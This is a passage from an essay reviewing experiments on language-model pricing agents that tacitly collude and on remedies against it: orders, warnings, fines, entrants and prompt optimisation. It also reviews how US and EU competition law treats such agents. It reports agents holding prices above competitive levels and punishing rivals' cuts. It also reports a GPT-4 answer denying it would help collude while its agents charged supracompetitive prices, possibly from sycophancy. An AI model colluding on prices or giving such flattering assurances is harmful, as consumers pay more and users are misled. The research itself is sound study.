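where *c* is the coefficient on the rival's last price and *b* the coefficient on the agent's own. This gives 0.20 for GPT-4 with the profit prompt and 0.03 with the undercutting prompt, still below the baseline. For the DeepSeek agents tested by Garra, it gives about 0.95 with either prompt, which looks like slow but nearly complete matching. However, *b* was close to 1 in those runs, so a small error in it would greatly change the result. Two prices that drift down together for unrelated reasons would also produce the same pattern.

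A more basic problem is that regressions require price variation. If neither firm in a stable cartel ever changes its price, a regression cannot show how severely either would punish a cut. Tran and Yu did not run forced-deviation tests on GPT-4, so the main evidence on whether it retaliated is still the regressions, which are inconclusive.

### Patience set during training

Training, like an instruction, can give a language model a longer horizon. Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn more reward more likely. Most of these runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, in games of 16 periods. In the patient version, each price received credit for the profit in its own period and in later ones, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the myopic version, the discount factor was 0. Both versions used the same prompt.

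The model trained against one of three opponents: a copy of itself, a program that matched the model's last price, or a program that charged the joint-monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. The third program stopped undercutting for ten periods if the model responded with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the program's own reduced price.

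After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with its own copy and forced a 10 per cent price cut. The table gives the results of the first training run of each kind.

| Opponent in training | Discount factor in training | Price against its own copy | Response to a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 1.47 | 0.03 |
| Price-matching program | 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
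| Price-matching program | 0 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| Undercutting program | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Undercutting program | 0 | 1.50 | 0.03 |

After training against copies of themselves, the patient and myopic models behaved almost identically. Both learned to add about 0.50 to their cost, and they kept roughly this markup when the currency unit changed and the competitive markup was 4.73. Their copies never systematically undercut them, so the models had no chance to learn that one firm's price could affect the other's later behaviour.

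Against the price-matching program, the patient model learned to keep its price close to the joint-monopoly level, because any cut would lead to a lower rival price in the next period. The myopic model undercut until it reached the competitive price. This is good evidence of patience, since the patient model gave up an immediate gain to protect later profit. But it never learned to punish price cuts, because the matching program never cut first. When two copies of the patient model were paired, both charged 2.00 and neither responded to a cut, so cutting was profitable.

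The patient model learned to match the undercutting program's price cuts when trained against it. Tran and Yu repeated this training nine times. In seven of the runs, two copies of the trained model kept their prices high, and in four of those seven, a 10 per cent cut lost money. In the other two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

Even where the copies punished cuts, the deterrent was weak. A price of 2.00 is above the joint-monopoly price, so cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable when the rival matched them. Tran and Yu calculate that if the two copies pass a 10 per cent cut back and forth, the cut loses money only for a firm with a discount factor above 0.91, which is slightly higher than the discount factor used in training.

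The model did not learn to fight a price war in any of these runs, although doing so would have earned about 5 per cent more than matching the rival's price. The patient model had an incentive to fight one, but this kind of training can reinforce only answers the model tries, and in each run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cut. Matching was easier to discover because the rival's last price was already in the prompt.

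To test this explanation, Tran and Yu forced the model to answer one in ten price cuts with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen that answer itself. All four patient runs then learned to start price wars, while a myopic run settled at the competitive price. The model therefore needed both a long horizon and exposure to price wars in training to learn to start them. In three of the four patient runs, it started them only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

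Programs that explore more widely can find punishments without this help. Q-learning programs try every price, and 49 of 50 learned the price war against the same opponent, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With a similar amount, only one in 50 learned it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used another learning method that can set any price and found punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. The failure of small language models to discover a price war therefore reflects their training more than a limit of algorithms in general.

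### Whether high prices need punishment to count as collusion

Two copies of the model trained against the price-matching program charge 2.00, and so do two copies of the model trained against the undercutting program, but only the second pair punishes price cuts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) sets out the disagreement over whether both count as collusion. Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition requires strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting them. Abada and colleagues reply that it is the prices that harm consumers, not the strategies or learning methods behind them.

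Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The definition comes from a 2024 paper that Harrington himself co-wrote, which says it is too early for a precise one. So the disagreement is partly about what "collusion" should mean.

Prices can also stay high without any threat of punishment. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, build a model that removes every means of colluding, yet it repeatedly produces collusive prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can keep prices high permanently without punishment, and notes that tests for punishment would miss such cases. If high prices alone count as collusion, finding collusion no longer implies that the firms are patient.

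The broader definition measures harm better, but it does not help to choose a remedy. The Qwen3-8B agents charged so much that they earned 11 per cent less than the competitive profit. A firm that undercut them for one period gained nearly four periods' worth of competitive profit over the following periods. Sellers in such a market have good reason to switch to a model that accounts for demand, and just one seller doing so could bring prices down.

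Better models may not help when rivals punish price cuts. In GPT-5.2's session at 1.81, a seller that tried a 10 per cent cut would have lost money. Lowering prices there requires changing how the agents respond, for example by hiding rivals' prices from them or shortening their horizon. Tran and Yu note that adding one sentence to GPT-5.2's goal stopped the punishment, which makes the distinction between a bias and an enforced cartel less sharp than it is for human firms. However, the firms in that session were earning about 47 per cent more than the competitive profit, so they would have little reason to add the sentence themselves.

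When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched Q-learning programs that had trained with different partners, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. New competitors or reshuffled pairings could therefore lower prices among such programs for a while, but programs that continue to learn can partly recover their high prices with a new partner.

Some remedies don't require finding the cause of high prices. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test based on an algorithm's data, which would forbid outcomes that would not be competitive under any beliefs about the market. Garra lowered prices by changing the agents' payoffs and by adding a competitor, without first checking whether the agents punished each other. A rule that banned only punishment would be narrower. When Tran and Yu paired the model trained against the price-matching program with the one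 trained against the undercutting program, both charged the same high price of 2.00, but only the second responded to a price cut, so the rule would catch only that one.

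## Instructions against collusion, and prompts tuned for profit

Tran and Yu brought GPT-5.2's prices down to the competitive level by changing its time horizon. A principal who wants competitive prices could also tell the agent directly not to collude. Researchers have tried this on several models and have also tried warnings, fines and an extra competitor. Depending on the model and the wording, prices fell almost to cost, fell part of the way, or rose.

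### An order to avoid tacit collusion

Keppo and colleagues told their GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. They ran each pairing five times.

| Pairing | Average price without the order | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One of each | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

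The order cancelled the effect of a discount factor of 0.95, but it also lowered prices further than ending collusion required. Two firms that charge the competitive price of 1.47 are not colluding, and these firms charged 1.04. At that price they kept almost no margin, like the myopic pairs that had no such order.

An agent that interpreted the order correctly would have looked for its most profitable price while ignoring any effect on its rival's later prices. Two firms that both do this end up at 1.47. The order ruled out only one way of keeping prices high, but it seems to have made the agents compete as hard as they could.

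The last row of the table fits the idea that GPT-5-mini agents try to charge slightly less than their rivals, which they can do only if they see the rival's price. When one seller could not see it, prices stopped at 1.44, only 2 per cent below the competitive level. A general preference for low prices would probably have pushed them lower in this pairing too. This explanation is still a conjecture because each pairing had only five runs.

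Keppo and colleagues call the order remarkably effective but doubt that it could serve as regulation. Firms may have no reason to add it, and a regulator may be unable to check whether they have. The overshoot further discourages firms from adding it, because two patient firms that did so would lose about 90 per cent of their profit, whereas a return to the competitive price would cost them only 7 per cent.

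### The same order given to two other models

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests a similar instruction on two other models. The default prompt tells the agent to maximize long-run profit. The longer version adds that the agent must avoid both intentional and tacit collusion, to keep the market competitive. Each version had 20 runs of 300 periods in the standard test market, and the prices below are averages over all periods.

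With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the order lowered the average price from 1.55 to 1.47, the competitive level. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, it raised the price from 1.67 to 1.90. Average profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 per hundred potential customers, though this could be due to chance. When the researchers also added Wikipedia's description of a cartel, the DeepSeek agents charged 2.07 and the GPT-5.4 agents still charged 1.47.

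The researchers think that the extra text made the small model less rational. This is plausible, because the model priced poorly even without that text. As a single seller, it earned only 72 per cent of the best possible profit. When its goal was to minimise the market price, it still charged 1.32, well above cost. Hints also had little effect. A prompt that recommended cooperation and warned of a price war left the price at 1.66, while an explicit order to collude raised it to 1.78.

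GPT-5.4's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers began each GPT-5.4 agent's market record with a round of prices within five cents of the competitive price. An agent that responded to the order by staying near those prices would end up at about 1.47 without knowing the competitive price. The GPT-5-mini agents had no such starting point, which may be one reason they overshot and GPT-5.4 did not. Starting GPT-5.4 at 2.00 would show whether it can find the competitive price by itself.

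### A warning, damages and a new competitor

Garra tried three ways of lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, each with the profit prompt and with the undercutting prompt. Each combination had seven runs. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods and p-values for the difference between the two prompts.

| Remedy | Profit prompt (P1) | Undercutting prompt (P2) | p-value | P1 runs above the competitive price |
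|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.01 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 3 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.09 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows. The entrant lowers it to 1.39.

The agents received a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained prices above the competitive level might lead to intervention or penalties, although there were no actual penalties. With the profit prompt, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, but prices still ended above the competitive level in six of the seven runs. Some plans mentioned antitrust compliance, but agents with the profit prompt also kept writing about keeping a proven, profitable equilibrium.

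With the warning, the price difference between the two prompts was still 0.13, more than a quarter of the distance between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices. It was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs per prompt are too few to rule out a difference of that size. The difference narrowed partly because prices rose slightly under the undercutting prompt.

For the second remedy, Garra left the prompt alone and reduced the profits that the agents saw in their records. The design follows a model by Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines do not change a cartel's long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge do. In each period, the harm done by a firm is the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473, multiplied by its sales. A running total *X* keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds 15 per cent of the new harm:

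$$X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\;p_t-1.473)\,q_t.$$

The firm then loses φ*X*, where φ is the probability that the regulator detects the overcharge. Garra subtracts this expected amount every period instead of drawing occasional fines at random. From period 25 onwards, φ is at least 2 per cent, and it rises with the average price over the last 25 periods and with any recent price increase.

If both firms stayed at the joint-monopoly price, φ would be 66 per cent. Each would lose about 16 of its profit of 33.75, leaving it with less than the competitive profit of 22.3. At a price of 1.73, each would lose only about 5 and keep 26. Two patient firms that knew the formula would do best by charging about 1.65, and each would keep nearly 27.

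The damages therefore left some reward for collusion, yet the agents ended much closer to the competitive price than a well-informed cartel would. They may simply have preferred the price range with the best past profits, and tried something else when the profit from high prices shrank. This requires neither patience nor fear of a regulator, and Garra found no clear sign in the plans that the agents had noticed a regulator. Agents with the profit prompt even wrote about maintaining stable coordination at around 1.47, the competitive price.

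The average price of 1.51 probably includes a few runs with much higher prices. With the profit prompt, damages averaged 4.7 per cent of profit in the last 50 periods, but at a steady price of 1.51 they would be well under 1 per cent.

The third remedy added a seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. It had the largest effect on prices, although much of that came from ordinary competition. With the entrant, even perfect collusion between the two language-model firms would raise their price only to 1.56. If the agents with the profit prompt had stayed at the same relative position between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, their price would have dropped from 1.73 to 1.49, which is about 60 per cent of the actual fall. Collusion could also raise the two firms' profits by only about 12 per cent, compared with 51 per cent without the entrant.

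The agents went further and charged less than the new competitive price, which cost them about a tenth of the competitive profit under the profit prompt. Garra notes that a regulator should not necessarily want this, and that the remedy requires a real seller with real products.

Garra also reports that all three remedies reduced the agents' talk of price wars, from 1,610 sentences to 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the entrant. But the count of 1,610 appears to cover 42 runs, and the others 14 each. If so, the agents averaged 38 such sentences per run without a remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the entrant, so only the entrant clearly reduced them.

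### Fines that are too small or badly aimed

Garra concludes that changing incentives works better than warning the agents. A larger study of a different market supports this. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms choose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

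Half of the runs without rules ended in severe market division. A written ban on collusion in the prompt did not reliably improve the results. In the third condition, a program monitored for signs of market division and could issue warnings, fine a firm 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and suspend it from the market. Severe market division fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

The firms in the third condition also received a notice in every round about their status and possible penalties, so the result reflects both the notices and the fines. The program also checked for the same specialisation that the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could avoid fines by producing a more even mix of products without producing more in total, so the result is weaker evidence about what customers paid.

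Fines did not always lower prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes a treatment in which a second copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a government official who could fine the two sellers. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, and in a market with three sellers it rose from 1.55 to 1.63.

With two sellers, these fines took 4.2 per cent of profit, about as much as Garra's damages. But Garra's damages rose steeply with the price, which made lower prices relatively more profitable. The official had instructions to fine as little as possible and followed no fixed schedule, so sellers had little chance to learn which prices would lead to fines. These sellers also ran on a weaker model than Garra's.

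### Why the order and the warning had different effects

The next table compares the effects of the added text on the average price in the standard test market.

| Model | Text added to a long-run profit goal | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, discount factor 0.95 | Order to avoid tacit collusion | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | Order to avoid all collusion | 1.55 | 1.47 |
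| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Order to avoid all collusion | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Notice that the government monitors the agent's behaviour | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | Warning of monitoring and possible penalties | 1.73 | 1.58 |

The wording explains part of the contrast between Garra's result and that of Keppo and colleagues. An order not to collude limits what the agent may do for profit, whereas a warning about penalties leaves profit as the goal and adds a possible cost. An agent weighing that cost might reasonably set a somewhat lower price that is still above the competitive level, as most of Garra's agents with the profit prompt did.

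But an order isn't always stronger than a warning. The small DeepSeek model charged slightly less when told of government monitoring, a change that could be due to chance, and more when ordered not to collude. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the type of wording. GPT-5-mini also reacted very strongly to its discount factor, so its response to the order fits a general tendency to overreact. That tendency may not carry over to other markets, since GPT-5-mini was one of the three models in the experiment where a written ban brought no reliable improvement, though the pooled results do not show how it responded on its own.

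Another difference is that, without the added text, the patient GPT-5-mini agents charged much more than Garra's agents, so their price had further to fall. This could explain a larger drop, but not a final price 0.43 below the competitive level. Testing the order and the warning separately on both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, with the same opening prices, would distinguish the effect of the wording from that of the model.

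A firm that wants to comply with the law will find it hard to predict how much profit it will lose by instructing its pricing agents not to collude. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 lost about 9 per cent of their profit, while those run by GPT-5-mini lost about 90 per cent.

### A program that writes the prompt

So far, people have written the pricing agents' instructions. Companies can also have a language model improve a prompt by rewriting it based on how well the agent performs. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, applied this method to two competing sellers running on GPT-5.2.

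The sellers' prompt had a fixed part and a part that could change. In the fixed part, Tian asked for prices that maximise the user's profits and urged the agent to explore widely, in much the same words as the EconEvals test. The fixed part did not mention the long run. At first, the changeable part contained no advice. Both sellers always had the same prompt, and each could see its rival's past prices but not the rival's costs, sales or profits.

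In each round of optimisation, the two sellers competed for 30 periods in each of four markets with different demand. The optimiser, another language model, then read each seller's record in each market and revised the advice after each record, making eight revisions per round. After three rounds, or 24 revisions, Tian also tested the sellers in four new markets. The optimiser had to give general advice without specific prices or profits and could not use the text as a secret channel between the sellers.

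The optimisation did not significantly change total profit in any round. Tian's charts show steadier prices, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under joint monopoly (p = 0.03 for the change after three rounds). Tian interprets this as more stable tacit collusion. The charts also show stable prices in the new markets, which Tian takes as evidence that the advice was not specific to the original four.

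Profits can move closer to the monopoly level without prices rising. Suppose each of two sellers would earn 30 under joint monopoly. If they earn 35 and 15, their average distance from 30 is 10. If they earn 25 each, it is 5, but the total is still 50. The sellers may therefore have learned to split about the same profit more evenly. They were already charging supracompetitive prices before the optimisation, and the results do not show that customers paid more after it.

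### Advice that nobody wrote

The optimised advice is written in ordinary business language. After one round, the advice was to consider the seller's price relative to its competitor's and to back away from prices where sales suddenly dropped. After two rounds, it was to raise the price when competitors' prices drifted upwards, while keeping a steady discount or premium. The third version was to be clearly cheaper than the competitor, avoid identical prices, and spend less time on experiments towards the end.

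In the passages that Tian prints, the goal is profit in each period, with no mention of long-run profit and no threat to punish a rival. Yet a seller that always keeps the same percentage discount matches a rival's price cut in full, which would look like punishment in the forced-deviation test. Tian did not force any price cuts, so we do not know whether the sellers behaved this way. The same advice could also have pushed prices down if both sellers tried to be the cheaper one.

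The advice may also reflect a longer horizon than its wording shows. The optimiser evaluated it on records of 30 periods, so it could favour a habit that lost a seller money at first but paid off later. Tran and Yu's training similarly gave each price credit for later profits while leaving the prompt unchanged. A firm could therefore end up with an agent that prices for long-run profit without ever writing "in the long run". To test this, a researcher could compare the advice from an optimiser that evaluates only the profit immediately following each price with the advice from one that evaluates the whole record.

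Tian's set-up made coordination easier than it would be for two independent firms. The optimiser read both sellers' records and wrote the same advice for both, and its objective was their combined profit. This resembles a software supplier serving both competitors more than a firm improving its own prompt. An optimiser working for one firm would have more reason to recommend taking customers from the other. To find out how much of the stability depended on the shared text, one could optimise each seller's advice separately and then pair the sellers with unfamiliar rivals.

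A firm that uses such a tool can't count on avoiding collusion just by keeping suggestive phrases out of its own instructions. It can read the advice the tool produces, which is in plain language, but a sentence about keeping a steady discount would probably not alarm anyone. If an order not to collude reduces profit, an optimiser that aims for profit could also remove the order or add advice that works against it. Keeping the order in the fixed part of the prompt would prevent its removal, but the firm would still need to test how the agent sets prices after each revision.

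## What competition law makes of an instruction to maximise long-run profit

Suppose two merchants sell competing products online, and each separately tells a language-model agent to maximise long-run profit. Each agent sees the rival's posted prices but nothing else about its business. The merchants have never spoken and neither wants to collude, but prices settle at 1.80, above the competitive price of 1.47. Fish and colleagues describe similar merchants, who harm consumers despite acting in good faith.

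Under current US and EU law, merchants who tell their pricing agents to maximise long-run profit have probably done nothing illegal. Economists treat patience as a condition for collusion, but a firm can be patient by itself, and liability depends on whether two firms agreed.

### High prices without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that all three require some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds". Similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, because each firm may be pursuing its own interests. Without direct evidence, a plaintiff has to point to "plus factors" that suggest an agreement. The court lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against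 the firm's own interests, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. Other facts can also count.

The case against the merchants is weak on each of these. Almost any seller with few rivals would gain from higher prices, so motive proves little, and there were no meetings or messages. An agent that keeps its price up is not acting against its own interests if it expects its rival to match a cut. The experiments' clearest examples of self-defeating prices came from agents that priced badly, such as the Gemini firms in Lee's markets that stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Treating self-defeating prices as evidence of collusion could therefore cast more suspicion on agents that had stopped experimenting than on agents that punish price cuts.

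EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm may adapt intelligently to its competitors' current and expected conduct. An agent that responds to a rival's posted price seems to be doing that. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a very similar prohibition, so the answer there is probably the same. A regulator could argue that the agents communicated through their prices, but that argument would make much ordinary online selling suspect.

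Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 warning by the economist Timo Klein that self-taught collusion may be very difficult to prosecute, because firms may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned. Even a firm that knew exactly what its agent was doing would be difficult to prosecute, because it would still have no agreement with anyone.

### Shared software and shared data

The answer could change if the merchants used the same vendor and their private data passed through it. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, discussed how this might work with a language model. Lawyers compare such arrangements to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, the competing customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. Glad said that cases depend on the agreement among the customers, whether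 the hub is a spreadsheet or a language model.

In Glad's example, two competitors adopt the same pricing model, feed it non-public data about prices or capacity, and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received, Glad would start the antitrust analysis with that understanding and, "in the right record", end it there too. He added that he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

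Civil courts have got further. The plaintiffs in *Cornish-Adebiyi* allege that Atlantic City casino-hotels sent current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a program called Rainmaker and, 90 per cent of the time, charged the rate it recommended. A lower court dismissed the complaint because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed in July 2026, which lets the case continue but does not establish that the hotels colluded. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive dismissal, less than a year after another had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging that these claims can survive if competitors pooled confidential data and fail if they did not.

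Using the same vendor would therefore not be enough to put the two merchants at risk, but the data they give it might be. In the pricing experiments, the prompt contains the seller's costs, sales and profits, which a real firm would keep secret. Glad points out that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, and that a model could become a hub if competing users know their confidential data goes into it. A merchant that never changed that setting could be closer to this situation than it realises. The link would be hard to prove, though, because the data would reach the rival only through a later version of the model, mixed with a lot of other text.

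Whether merchants know the prompt's effect could also matter. A vendor might send both merchants the profit prompt and tell them that everyone's prices rise when all sellers use it. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had received the same letter, could see that their competitors had received it too, and went along with its demands. Merchants who knowingly adopted the vendor's template together might be in a similar position. But a merchant that reads the research and chooses the profit prompt for itself has still acted alone.

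### Rules written for pricing software

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms of a settlement, which a judge approved in May 2026, according to Law360's case page for *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported.

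With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use non-public data from one owner's properties to recommend rents to another. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. It may still use public information, including advertised rents. In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) filed another proposed judgment in the same case, which adds that information does not become non-public just because someone sells it by subscription. The RealPage judgment binds only the company and those acting with it, so it does not reach the merchants. Even a landlord could have its own agent read rivals' advertised rents without doing anything the judgment restricts.

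Some of the other terms are more relevant to prompt wording, because they deal with software that favours increases. If RealPage limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limit must be the same in both directions. RealPage also can't offer automatic acceptance of recommendations unless the customer has set the permitted range. A default that favours increases can raise prices without any shared data, much as the profit prompt did.

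California's rule, *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, covers all industries and has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price. Paul, Weiss notes in *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* that the definition does not distinguish between public and private data. Two merchants with the same agent software, each reading the other's posted prices, might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm. Using one is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy or similar agreement, or if someone coerces another person into adopting a recommended price. The lawyer Caroline Ziser Smith writes in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the law prohibits the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard. The merchants might find it harder to get a lawsuit dismissed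 early, but without an agreement or coercion they should still win.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, goes further but covers only housing. Multifamily Dive describes it as the first state ban on setting rents with pricing algorithms. According to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, the law bars landlords from pooling any type of rental data for pricing. A service that combined only advertised rents could therefore break the New York law while complying with the RealPage judgment. It is less clear whether the law covers an agent that works for one landlord and reads its rivals' advertisements. The law doesn't apply to the two merchants, because they don't rent out homes.

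A federal judge has temporarily blocked New York from enforcing part of this law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

### The prompt as evidence

Glad argues that moving a conspiracy into software leaves more evidence, because every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log and every change of settings has a timestamp. A prompt is also a dated, written record of what the principal wanted. But long-run profit is an ordinary business aim that could appear in almost any company's annual report. A court would learn more from an instruction to follow a rival's price increases, or from the history of edits to the prompt. If a firm had tested ten wordings in a simulation and kept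 the one that produced the highest prices, it could hardly claim that it didn't expect the effect. Choosing a more competitive wording after the same tests would be good evidence of care.

Glad thinks intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew". The experiments suggest that most principals would know very little about how their prompts affect prices. Even experts would have struggled to predict how much prices would differ between the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt, or that an order not to collude would raise one small model's prices.

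Asking the model whether it would collude does not help a merchant much either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers if they used it to set prices. It replied, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel", and offered to help set fair and competitive prices independently. Agents running on GPT-4 had already charged supracompetitive prices in the main experiment. Fish and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could be due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that please the user. The statement about not joining a cartel may also have been accurate, since the agents never made an agreement. But a merchant would naturally take the whole answer as a promise about prices. In court, the exchange would be evidence that the merchant acted in good faith, but also that the merchant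 had thought about the risk.

Another difficulty is whether an agent's notes are evidence of the merchant's intent. One GPT-5.2 agent in Tran and Yu's tests planned to match its rival's price cuts and raise its price again once the rival's had recovered. A prosecutor would be interested in that plan if an executive had emailed it. In Glad's account, however, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, so the plan is weak evidence of intent for a merchant who never read it. This could give firms a reason not to read the notes.

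Glad tries to remove that excuse. He told companies that they have no serious compliance programme if nobody understands how their pricing technology works, and that "The model did it" is not compliance. Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet, because researchers cannot yet fully explain how a prompt produces a price. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports more practical advice from September 2026, when he told companies to know what data goes into their tools, where the outputs go, and whether anyone is pooling competitors' non-public information. The two merchants could pass all these checks and still charge 1.80.

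### Proposals for reaching independent agents

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, the software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) propose regulating the instructions. They want firms to disclose their pricing prompts and test different wordings in simulations before using them, and they want regulators to clarify when similar prompts create a legal risk. They base this on a small experiment in which two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. The agents divided the market completely after two rounds when given a neutral prompt about efficiency. They had only partly specialised after five rounds when told to dominate and undercut the competitor.

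A ten-round test of each prompt is weak evidence for a new rule. A lawyer checking prompts for dangerous language would probably object to "attack strategies" and approve "efficient production", although "efficient production" led to faster market division. The effect of a wording also varies between models, so a list of approved wordings would soon be out of date. Public disclosure could help agents coordinate by letting each firm see how its rival's agent will behave. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice not to publish information about pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat it as communication or tacit collusion with competitors. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid this problem, but the regulator would still have to work out how the prompts affect the agents' behaviour.

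A regulator could avoid interpreting the instruction's wording by auditing the agents' behaviour, for example by requiring tests like Tran and Yu's forced price cuts and looking for punishment. But matching a rival's lower price is normally lawful and often good for customers, so a ban on strong responses could protect high prices from competition. The regulator would also need working copies of the agents, and a new model or a revised prompt could make the results obsolete. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and research, in which case the same prompt might lead to higher prices after the next round of training.

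The remaining option is to judge the prices alone, which would protect customers from high prices whatever the cause. But the researchers know the competitive price in their experiments only because they wrote the demand formula. In a real market, a regulator would have to estimate costs and demand, and a high price might reflect a better product. Fining the two merchants for a result they neither intended nor could easily have foreseen would also be harsh, although a court could order them to change their agents instead.

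American lawyers had much the same argument about human managers in the 1960s. Donald Turner, later head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that no sensible court order could stop a few large firms from keeping their prices high, because a judge can't tell managers to ignore how their rivals will react. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied that courts could treat such prices as a tacit agreement.

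Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the prices. A court could order a firm to hide rivals' prices from its agent, or to tell the agent that future profit does not count. The second instruction lowered GPT-5.2's average price to 1.48, but it pushed another model's prices far below the competitive level, so such an order would need testing on each model. It would also make the agent worse at legitimate long-term decisions, such as charging a low introductory price to win customers.
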